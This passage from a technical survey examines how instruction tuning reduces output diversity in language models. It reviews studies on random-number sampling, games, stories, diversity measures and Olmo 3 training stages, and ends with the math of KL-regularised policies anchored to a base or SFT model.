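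$$\sum_t H(y_t\mid y_{<t}) = H(Y) = H(Z) + H(Y\mid Z)$$

The left side adds up the average next-token entropies over the whole response, and the right side splits that total into the entropy of the ending and the entropy of everything else given the ending. If a model chooses evenly among 8 endings and among 4 ways of telling each, the total is 3 + 2 = 5 bits. If it always ends with a wedding but chooses evenly among 32 ways of getting there, the total is still 0 + 5 = 5 bits.

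Two measures of wording can give opposite results after fine-tuning, evidently because a model can use a richer vocabulary while repeating much the same explanation. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, had three pairs of base and tuned models explain their answers to multiple-choice questions, five times per question. They measured the share of distinct word pairs in the explanations and how much the five explanations overlapped. On commonsense questions, tuning raised Mistral 7B's share of distinct pairs from 0.719 to 0.750 but lowered the dissimilarity between its explanations from 0.833 to 0.745. Across three models and three tests, the explanations became more alike every time, while the share of distinct pairs rose in some cases and fell in others.

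For a stated distribution, the usual measure is the total-variation (TV) distance between the requested frequencies p and the actual ones q:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_y|p(y)-q(y)|$$

The total variation distance between a model's output distribution and the target distribution runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. If a model is asked to simulate a fair die and always rolls a six, the distance is 5/6, or about 0.83. More variety isn't always better by this measure. If the user wants heads 70 percent of the time and the model produces heads half the time, its output has more entropy than the user asked for and is 0.2 away from the target.

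### The text-davinci-002 episode

Much of the early discussion of mode collapse in language models goes back to the same Conjecture post, which the pseudonymous researcher janus wrote in November 2022. It compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model from OpenAI.

When janus asked text-davinci-002 whether bugs are real, it gave nearly the same response every time. The response was that there is no one answer, and many of its tokens had a probability above 99 percent. When janus rewrote part of it by hand and let the model continue, the text usually drifted back to the conclusion that each individual must decide.

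Results were similar for random numbers. When asked for an integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. A model that imitates a person might reasonably be biased, since some people are poor at generating random numbers. To rule this out, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still strongly favoured the highest number. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, its numbers were relatively even, more so than davinci's. The collapse depended on the format and was worst in questions and instructions.

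Raising the sampling temperature didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 it made little difference, and at 1.9 the responses followed the usual template until the first nonsensical token, then soon degenerated into nonsense. Raising the temperature had worked well for Kadavath and colleagues, but their models chose among a few lettered options, all of them sensible. In free text, a high temperature also raises the probability of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context.

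The post originally had "due to RLHF" in its title. RLHF seemed a natural explanation, since log loss rewards calibrated uncertainty and reinforcement learning tends to reduce entropy. Several credible sources later told janus that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and janus added a correction. OpenAI disclosed the actual method soon afterwards. According to a comment on *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, the company had fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations and on model samples that raters scored 7 out of 7. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account and adds that the successor, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF.

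The correction counts against blaming reinforcement learning alone, but it doesn't show that plain imitation was responsible. Raters chose some of the training examples, so their preferences shaped the model even without a reward model.

Further tests at Conjecture in 2023 compared text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, with text-davinci-002 and a base model, and found less collapse in the RLHF model. On janus's first number prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models. The write-up suggested that the KL penalty might limit entropy loss in RLHF. However, two of the four prompts imitated a Python session and a command line, formats in which janus had already found little collapse.

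The writer gwern objected that next-token entropy can miss a collapse like the one in the wedding stories. He suggested measuring entropy over longer passages, or comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. He had also found that text-davinci-003 had a much narrower range in poetry than the other tuned model, text-davinci-002. It kept producing sentimental verse, while text-davinci-002 could easily change topic or form. The Conjecture researcher replied that they had tried embeddings and given up, because the distances were large even between similar responses.

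Both observations can be true. Next-token entropy captures nearly all the diversity in a random number, which is a single short answer, but it can miss similarity between poems, since two poems can differ at every token and still be the same kind of poem. The RLHF model may well have been less collapsed on numbers and more collapsed on verse. OpenAI had also changed the training data between the models, so the episode can't establish which method reduces diversity more.

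### Numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, made a cleaner comparison by holding the base model constant. They compared Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of each size. One was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from the openly documented Tulu 3 recipe, one with SFT only, one with DPO, and one with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

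They first asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. The base models' answers were clearly less even than a true random sample, with a mild preference for 7. The tuned models' answers deviated from an even distribution roughly ten times as much or more, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. Larger models did worse than smaller ones among both the base and the tuned models.

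When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the totals for each number became more even in every model, and at 70 billion parameters three of the four tuned models were more even than the base model. But even totals don't imply randomness. Ten random draws from eleven numbers have only about a 0.15 percent chance of all being different, yet this was the most common outcome for every tuned model. The base models most often produced three repeats, as random draws do.

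The games tested whether an opponent could exploit predictability. In Rock Paper Scissors, each model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. In Hide & Seek, the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The scores are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Model | Rock Paper Scissors, 8B | Rock Paper Scissors, 70B | Hide & Seek, 8B | Hide & Seek, 70B |
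|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model scores better than the tuned models in every column, but it is still much more predictable than a random player. In Rock Paper Scissors, it typically gave its most likely move a probability of about one half, while a random player would give each move one third.

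To test creative writing, West and Potts had the 70-billion-parameter base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model each generate five four-line poems on each of four everyday topics, such as coffee and sleep. People then made 720 comparisons between random pairs of poems, judging originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model produced the top poem for originality on all four topics, but never for pleasantness. It produced the most preferred poem on one topic, although its poems had the lowest median rank.

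Four contests are a very small sample, and originality is only indirect evidence of output diversity, since a model could write the same original poem every time. The ratings are better evidence about the reward. Preference was slightly negatively correlated with originality (−0.08) and positively correlated with pleasantness (0.34), so a reward model trained on such ratings is unlikely to favour unusual poems.

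### Sampling from a stated distribution

A request for "a random number" leaves some room for interpretation. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) removed this ambiguity in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* by stating the probabilities in the prompt. Their five targets were an even choice among five options, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, and two uneven distributions over five options. They sampled each model 200 times per target and averaged the total variation (TV) distances.

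| Model | Base | Tuned | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

A model that always gave the single most likely answer would have distances of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 on the five targets, an average of 0.54. Tuned Qwen had exactly these distances, so its answers on each target hardly varied.

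The base models again did better than the tuned ones but were still unreliable. All three missed both uneven five-option targets by 0.30 or more, and Jang and colleagues count anything over 0.20 as a failure. Tuning didn't always make results worse. On the 70/30 target, tuned Llama came within 0.02, compared with 0.15 for its base model.

To test whether more training of any kind has this effect, Jang and colleagues also measured Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained from the same base model on trillions of additional non-instruction tokens. Its average distance was 0.17, slightly better than the base model's. They also added varying fractions of the weight changes that turn Qwen's base model into the tuned one. The distance grew with the fraction, from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it. For OLMo 2, whose developers publish the model at every training stage, the distance rose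 from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after verifiable-reward training.

Tuning may leave a model able to express a distribution in one response even when it fails to reproduce that distribution across separate calls. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a tuned OpenAI model with no public base version, to choose A 70 percent of the time and B otherwise, and it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was evidently using the instruction. When they asked it to write out the distribution or list examples from it, the average distance over the five target distributions was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it sampled one answer per call.

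This matters to researchers who use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. When GPT-4o answered 100 opinion questions as 100 people with different demographic profiles, the distance between its pooled answers and the real survey results was 0.46. Asking the model once for the distribution of opinion reduced the distance to 0.22. For this use, a user can get the distribution from a tuned model without a different KL anchor. That doesn't help when each response has to stand alone, as in a simulation where every character acts on its own opinion.

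A base model can have several distributions to preserve for the same task. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, ran 15 random-choice tasks, such as picking a digit or rolling a die, on OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. They introduced the answer in 100 different ways, from "drum roll" to "according to my calculations", and took 2,000 valid samples for each. The base models' distributions changed a great deal with the wording. For a random digit, one opening produced a peak at 7 and another produced a strong preference for 1. After SFT, all 100 distributions converged on nearly the same one, which was close to what the base model had already produced for one of the openings.

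Some of the base model's variety appears only across prompts. This limits how much a base anchor can diversify random choices, because the KL penalty compares the policy and the anchor on the same prompt. If the base model gives 7 a high probability for one wording of a random-number prompt, the penalty will push the policy to do the same.

### Counting different answers

To measure diversity in text, researchers have to decide which responses count as different. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, with ten samples per question. Liu put two answers in the same cluster if at least 40 percent of the adjacent character pairs found in either answer appeared in both. The base model averaged 9.26 clusters per question, out of a possible ten, and the tuned model averaged 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster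 on 1 percent of questions for the base model and 28.5 percent for the tuned model.

The size of this gap depends heavily on the set-up. Liu capped answers at 40 tokens, and raising the cap to 200 on 50 of the questions increased the tuned model's average from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. Liu attributes part of the increase to the measure, which is less likely to group longer answers together. Comparing only opening sentences can make a model whose answers diverge later look less diverse than it is.

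Character pairs can also overstate diversity. On 322 of the 790 questions, Liu found that the tuned model's answers differed in wording but formed a single cluster by embedding. For instance, ten answers about swallowing watermelon seeds all said that the seeds pass through harmlessly. However, a third method found around five clusters per question, more than the 3.58 that character pairs gave. It groups two answers only if each logically implies the other, so an extra detail in one answer is enough to separate them. There is no single correct number of different answers, and a comparison is only informative if the same method and length limit apply to both models.

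Other models lost much less. By the same character-pair measure, Llama 3.1 8B had 9.46 clusters as a base model and 9.31 after the full Tulu 3 recipe, a difference that chance could easily explain. The same recipe at the same size scored −55.2 at Hide & Seek in West and Potts's experiment, so a model can become highly predictable when choosing a hiding place and still answer factual questions in nearly as many ways as its base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found with Olmo 3 checkpoints that the loss of diversity also depends on the training data.

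Stories give a better test of variety in meaning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) had models write stories that begin "Once upon a time". Another language model gave each story a one-word label for each of eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre, and the paper averaged the entropies of the labels. This measure would detect the lack of variety in the wedding stories, at least if every story had the same summary.

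The models tested were Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion. Story variety increased with size in the base models but mostly decreased in the tuned ones, so the gap between them grew. Results from small models may therefore understate how much variety large models lose in fine-tuning. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one response, recovered some variety but never closed the gap.

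### When variety includes errors

Most measures of diversity count a failed response as one more different response, so a model that outputs random characters would score as maximally diverse. Base models are far from that, but they often ignore the request or wander off topic, which can raise their measured diversity. The figure of 9.26 clusters on TruthfulQA has the same problem, because ten different answers to a factual question usually include several wrong ones.

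Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, propose counting only the responses that are good enough. For K responses to a prompt, their measure is

$$\mathrm{Div}=\frac{\text{number of distinct meanings among the valid responses}}{K}$$

They applied it first to programs, for which a computer can check both conditions. They turned 108 competition problems into open-ended tasks that specify the input but not what the program should compute. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two programs have the same meaning if they give the same outputs on every test input.

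Suppose a base model writes 32 programs, of which 4 work and all 4 do different things. Its score is 4/32, or 0.125. If a tuned model writes 28 working programs out of 32 but half of the 28 are duplicates, it has 14 distinct working programs and a score of 0.44. The tuned model repeats itself far more, but it produces over three times as many distinct working programs.

Shypula and colleagues compared Llama base models with versions trained by SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The models wrote programs, as well as stories for 100 creative-writing prompts, and a language model judged the stories' quality and similarity. Measured by similarity alone, the preference-tuned models were much less diverse than the base models, by 2.3 standard deviations for programs and 4.6 for stories. When diversity was adjusted for quality, they were more diverse, by 1.3 and 1.5 standard deviations. Among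 valid programs, preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than SFT models did, but they produced so many more valid programs that they still produced more distinct ones.

One version of the measure for programs averages over pairs and counts a working program and a broken one as completely different, so 16 copies of one working program together with 16 broken ones would score 0.52. This flaw favours models with a middling success rate. The measure for stories avoids it by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of both, and gives the same ranking.

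These results are a strong argument against using a base model directly for varied, usable output, but a weaker one against using it as an anchor. The finished product doesn't sample from the anchor, and the reward can train the policy to avoid broken programs and stories that ignore the prompt. A base model's suitability as an anchor depends on how varied its good responses are and how much the penalty pulls the policy towards its bad ones. Shypula and colleagues compared diversity among valid programs for SFT and preference-tuned models, but not base models, so it remains unclear how varied a base model's good responses are. The pull towards bad responses is a real drawback, because the penalty rewards responses to which the anchor gives high probability, including mistakes.

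### How diversity relates to calibration

Output diversity and calibration overlap on factual questions. If a model puts nearly all its probability on a single answer that is often wrong, as the tuned Gemma models did, it becomes both less varied and less well calibrated.

For open-ended requests, a well-calibrated model's outputs need not be diverse, because calibration doesn't constrain how the model divides its probability among, say, a hundred equally good stories. Diversity doesn't guarantee calibration either. A model that picks evenly among four options when it could have worked out the right one gives varied answers but is badly underconfident.

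Proskurina and colleagues measured calibration and output diversity in the same models, and changes in one did not reliably accompany changes in the other. For example, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B's explanations were more varied before tuning than after, with dissimilarity scores of 0.783 and 0.720. But the base model was badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.330, because its stated confidence averaged 49 percent while it answered 82 percent of the questions correctly. The tuned model had the same accuracy, but its stated confidence averaged 90 percent and its ECE was 0.085.

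The tuned model's good result is partly due to the easy test. Its stated confidence was 90 to 92 percent on all three tests, but it got only 68 percent right on MMLU, where the ECE of its stated confidence was 0.237. Token probabilities avoid this problem, and on ARC-Easy they gave an ECE of 0.080 for the base model and 0.085 for the tuned model. Tuning made the explanations more alike, but it left calibration by this measure almost unchanged.

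## Which training stage removes diversity

If several responses to a prompt have the same reward, the optimal policy under the KL penalty keeps the anchor's relative probabilities for them. An SFT anchor can therefore preserve only the diversity that remains after SFT. So the second premise of the case for a base anchor depends on how much of the diversity loss happens during SFT.

Earlier studies each attributed the loss of diversity to one method: RLHF in summaries, DPO in stories, and SFT in reasoning. The best current evidence suggests that SFT usually removes the most diversity, but that the amount removed depends on the demonstrations.

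### Three routes from one base model

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras measured the output diversity of 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops the model, releases a version after every training stage. Apart from the base model, the versions belong to three lineages.

- The three Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. For SFT, two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, supplied about 2.3 million examples. DPO and then verifiable-reward training followed.
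- The three Instruct models answer directly and went through the same sequence of methods. However, their SFT stage started from the Think model that had just finished SFT, not from the base model. It used about 2.2 million examples from a wider mixture of sources.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped SFT and DPO. Reinforcement learning started directly from the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general chat.

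Even the base model is trained on more than web text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a late phase of pretraining that deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces. A base model trained without that phase might produce more varied outputs before fine-tuning.

Karouzos and colleagues used 15 tasks, covering summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested values. For each prompt they drew 16 responses at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which leaves out the least likely tokens. These sampling settings made the base model's output about 11 percent less diverse than its recommended settings did, a small drop compared with the losses from training. They removed the reasoning traces, so the results cover only final answers.

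Their main measure turns each response into an embedding and averages the distance between all 120 pairs:

$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j),\qquad K=16$$

D is zero if all the responses have the same embedding. The paper also measures variety in wording, contradictions between responses, and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different responses.

### Losses at each stage

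The table gives the change in D at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Nearly all of Think's drop in diversity happened during SFT. Instruct lost more diversity than Think during DPO. Both final models had a Vendi score of about 1.8 effective responses, down from about 3.4 for the base model.

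The Instruct figure for SFT can be misleading because it compares Instruct-SFT with a base model that it did not start from. During training, SFT first reduced average diversity from 100 percent to 38 percent in the Think stage, then raised it to 62 percent in the Instruct stage. Diversity fell to 39 percent after DPO and finally to 34 percent.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. WritingPrompts asks for stories, PRISM covers contested values, and CRUXEval asks what a program will output.

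| Task | Think, SFT | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO | Instruct, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPrompts | −56 | −49 | −9 | −4 |
| PRISM | −75 | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | −73 | −73 | −4 | 0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | −64 | −39 | +21 | −37 |
| TruthfulQA | −66 | −8 | −48 | −12 |
| CRUXEval | −60 | −9 | −63 | −3 |

Even in the Instruct lineage, SFT removes more diversity than DPO on nine of the 15 tasks, including stories and contested values, where people have most reason to want variety. For those tasks, the second premise of the case for a base anchor looks right, since an SFT anchor from either lineage would already have lost at least half of the base model's diversity. On TruthfulQA, the Instruct-SFT model kept 92 percent of that diversity, so a base anchor would have been only slightly more diverse.

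The DPO results also show that anchoring to an SFT model doesn't guarantee that its diversity survives training, at least at the setting of β used. Ettinger and colleagues used the model that DPO started from as the reference, with β = 5 applied to log-probabilities averaged over each response's tokens. DPO still removed more than a third of the diversity that remained in Instruct-SFT.

Reinforcement learning was the last stage in both lineages and had no KL penalty, so it had no anchor. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without a penalty can partly undo earlier narrowing, and the small gain in diversity for Think might support this. But they had no matching run with a penalty, and the same recipe reduced diversity in Instruct.

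They also tested whether Think's answers are alike simply because the model reasons before answering. They suppressed the reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block, and report that diversity did not recover. Their results broadly support this, except on the three summarisation tasks, where the final Think model's diversity roughly doubled without reasoning. The summaries also got worse. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, a judge model preferred the summaries written without reasoning to the reference summaries 50 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for those written with reasoning.

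Studies of the earlier OLMo 2 models find that diversity falls during training, but they differ on which stage matters most. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures how unpredictable each response remains to a language model given the others. On two sets of prompts, OLMo 2 7B lost diversity at every stage, including the final reinforcement learning. In Jang and colleagues' random-choice tests, SFT and DPO reduced OLMo 2's diversity by similar amounts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) compares SFT and DPO on story generation and concludes that their effects depend on the training recipe and model size.

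### Fewer errors, or fewer good answers

Karouzos and colleagues calculated D twice on tasks with checkable answers, once for all 16 responses and once for only the correct ones. Training has removed good alternatives if diversity falls just as much among the correct responses, but it has mostly removed errors if diversity falls only in the full set.

IFEval and HumanEval give very different results. IFEval contains writing requests with rules that a program can check, such as a word limit, while HumanEval asks for short programs. The table compares the base model with the final Instruct model.

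| Task | All responses, base | All responses, Instruct | Correct only, base | Correct only, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 |

On IFEval, diversity fell by more than half among correct responses too. On HumanEval, most of the base model's variety came from programs that didn't work, and its correct programs were only slightly more varied than Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute 83.4 percent of the diversity loss on IFEval to narrowing among correct responses, compared with less than 10 percent on HumanEval.

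The contrast makes sense because a response that breaks a word limit may otherwise be ordinary, so removing such errors hardly changes the range of content. Broken programs can fail in many ways, so removing them reduces diversity more. A base anchor would therefore protect many acceptable alternatives on IFEval, but on HumanEval it would mostly pull the policy towards broken code.

The contrast between IFEval and HumanEval is more reliable than the exact percentages. Dividing the average losses in the table gives 91 percent for IFEval and 10 percent for HumanEval. For MBPP, another programming test, the reported share of real narrowing is 38 percent, but the same division gives 62 percent.

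The correct-only measure also has a selection problem, because it needs at least two correct responses to a prompt. The base model rarely solved HumanEval problems, so its score comes from the few it could solve, which were probably the easier ones. A separate comparison of program structure does support the main result, with average distances between correct programs of 0.590 for the base model and 0.593 for Instruct.

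Shypula and colleagues left open how varied a base model's good responses are, and these measurements help answer that question. On IFEval, the base model's good responses are about twice as varied as Instruct's. On GSM8K, its correct solutions score 0.135, compared with 0.074 for Instruct and 0.050 for Think. Because stories have no answer key, the method can't be used to determine how much of the base model's variety in fiction is worth keeping.

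### What RL-Zero kept

A KL penalty toward the base model can't explain RL-Zero's 93 percent, because RL-Zero started from the base model but was trained without a KL anchor. Ettinger and colleagues write that RL-Zero follows their main reinforcement-learning recipe except for the response length and the evaluation settings, and that recipe leaves out the KL penalty to allow larger changes to the policy.

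It also improved much less than the other lineages. The table shows story diversity, how often a judge model chose the stories over the base model's, and accuracy on GSM8K. The last column shows accuracy when the most common answer among 16 samples is used.

| Model | Story diversity | Stories preferred to base | GSM8K, one answer | GSM8K, most common of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | n/a | 56% | 80% |
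| RL-Zero, mathematics | 0.543 | 50% | 61% | 83% |
| RL-Zero, general chat | 0.523 | 54% | 61% | 83% |
| Instruct | 0.202 | 97% | 80% | 88% |
| Think | 0.199 | 97% | 93% | 93% |

The mathematics version's stories were as varied as the base model's but no better. Its rewards concerned mathematics, so training probably had very little effect on its fiction. In such cases, "retained diversity" means that the model has changed little.

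The variety helped somewhat on GSM8K. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 22 percentage points for the mathematics version of RL-Zero, but by less than one point for Think, whose answers were nearly always the same. RL-Zero still fell well short of Think, which was more accurate with one answer than RL-Zero was with 16.

Cases where the reward covered the task being measured are more informative. With rewards for following instructions, RL-Zero's strict accuracy on IFEval rose from 45 to 60 percent, and the diversity of its correct responses rose from 0.333 to 0.371. So reinforcement learning can improve a model without reducing the diversity of its correct responses, although Instruct reached 82 percent on the same test.

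General-chat rewards had a less clear effect. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the judge preferred responses from the version trained with these rewards to the base model's 77 percent of the time, while D fell from 0.319 to 0.155. The Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, so the two measures differ on how much variety was lost as quality improved.

The amount of training is also uncertain. Karouzos and colleagues report about 105,000 prompts for each original RL-Zero version, whereas Ettinger and colleagues report 13,300 for mathematics. A smaller prompt set could partly explain why the mathematics version changed so little elsewhere.

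### SFT can make a model too varied

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that SFT can leave a model's outputs either too similar or too varied. They judge diversity against the distribution that the fine-tuning data came from, which they call the target. The Olmo 3 results alone might suggest that SFT always narrows a model, by varying amounts.

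Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt are identical:

$$C(p)=\sum_y p(y)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

Here p is the target and q is the model. If R is above 1, the model's outputs repeat too often, and if it is below 1, they are too varied. In the earlier season example, the even distribution has a collision probability of 0.25 and the one that favours summer has 0.94, so R is about 3.8 when the even distribution is the target.

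To see why errors can go in either direction, imagine training many models on different samples of the same data. Let b be the average error in their probabilities. The expected gap in collision probability is

$$\mathbb{E}[C(q)]-C(p)=\text{variance}+\lVert b\rVert^2+2\,p\cdot b$$

The variance between the models and the squared error can't be negative, so neither can lower the gap, and any positive value adds repetition. The last term can be negative if the models give too little probability to the target's common answers. Suppose the target is 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and every model gives 50 percent to each. The variance is zero, the squared error is 0.08 and the last term is −0.16. The gap is the sum of these, −0.08, so the models are too varied.

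The gap also has a limit:

$$|C(q)-C(p)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

with the KL divergence in natural units instead of bits. SFT's log loss reduces this divergence. If it falls to 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that fits its target distribution closely enough must therefore reproduce the target's diversity, whatever that is.

Skobelev and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four small Gemma and Qwen models on answers to three large opinion surveys. They used the ordinary SFT loss, without any of the modifications designed to protect diversity. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated themselves too much, with median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all four had median ratios within 10 percent of 1 on every survey.

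Fine-tuning on small datasets could reduce diversity at first. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to human diversity, but early fine-tuning raised its ratio on the US General Social Survey to 2.22 before it recovered. A developer who stopped training at that point would have concluded that SFT causes mode collapse.

In a second experiment, the same four models were fine-tuned on Python programs people had submitted to coding contests. Whole programs rarely match exactly, so the researchers measured variety by how similar the programs were in structure. Before fine-tuning, the two Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, and the two Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level, making the Qwen models' programs less varied.

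The results show that SFT does not inherently make a model's outputs more alike when it has enough data from a varied target. They don't measure how much diversity SFT removes from a model that has only been pretrained, because all four models had already been instruction-tuned before these experiments, although the paper calls them base models.

### The breadth of the demonstrations

The two studies are compatible because they compare the tuned model with different things. A model that perfectly matches demonstrations much narrower than the base model's output will lose most of the base model's diversity. Answers from thousands of survey respondents are a broad target, but Think learned from the responses of two related reasoning models, which are probably a narrow one, and lost 62 percent of its diversity.

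The second SFT stage in the Instruct lineage also fits this explanation, because diversity rose on 13 of the 15 tasks when training continued on a broader mixture. Not all of the recovered variety was useful. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the reference fell from 97 to 20 percent as diversity rose. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, both diversity and quality improved.

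The link between broad data and diversity in Olmo 3 is only a correlation. Karouzos and colleagues say that where diversity collapses "co-varies" with the data, and they did not measure how varied the demonstrations were. The Think and Instruct stages also differed in their prompts, format, learning rate and starting point. Think's SFT stage used 45.4 billion tokens and Instruct's used 3.4 billion, so the amount of training could explain part of the difference.

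The sources also overlapped more than their names suggest. Karouzos and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 as sources for Instruct, but Ettinger and colleagues replaced responses from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with responses from GPT-4.1. The mixture still drew on more than 20 sets of prompts, so its breadth may have come as much from the range of tasks as from the number of sources.

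A direct test would fine-tune copies of one base model on the same prompts for the same number of steps, varying only how many sources wrote the responses. If using fewer sources reduced diversity, developers could make an SFT anchor more varied by drawing its demonstrations from more sources, and would have less to gain from switching to a base anchor.

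## What a policy inherits from its anchor

The third premise of the case for a base anchor is that the trained policy inherits the anchor's calibration and diversity. The exact solution to the KL-regularised objective shows what an ideally trained policy would inherit. That policy multiplies the anchor's probability for each response by a factor that depends on the response's reward and β, then renormalises. Responses with equal rewards therefore keep their relative probabilities, so the premise holds among them. Where rewards differ, it can fail badly, even with perfect training.

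### The target distribution

For a given prompt, the policy that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the target distribution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from this formula, which was already known.

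Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_anchor(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals π\*, so π\* is the single best policy. (Logarithms from here on are natural, which puts entropy and KL divergence in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

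Dividing the target probabilities of two responses removes Z:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{anchor}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, the target policy keeps the anchor's ratio between their probabilities at any β, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If the anchor makes one good story a hundred times as likely as another that raters like just as much, the target does too, and weakening the penalty doesn't change that ratio. When the rewards differ, the odds change exponentially with the reward gap divided by β. A gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 7.4 at β = 0.5 and by about 485 million at β = 0.05.

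Pass-or-fail rewards suit a base anchor best. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the target approaches the anchor with its failing responses removed, which he calls the filtered model. The remaining responses keep their relative probabilities, so the policy would drop the base model's errors and keep all the variety among its correct answers.

A real network may not be able to represent the filtered model, and a small β can then harm diversity. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible responses, three of them valid. One candidate policy is valid 93 percent of the time and spreads its probability almost exactly as the filtered model does. Another is valid 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on one response. With his numbers, the narrow candidate scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.06, because its extra validity then outweighs its larger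 KL penalty.

Practical algorithms add a further gap because many of them optimise approximations of this objective, as Fan (2026) notes in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

### The anchor as a prior

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief by the evidence to get an updated belief. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the anchor as the prior and the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. Training then amounts to variational inference, which searches the distributions a model can represent for one close to the exact updated belief.

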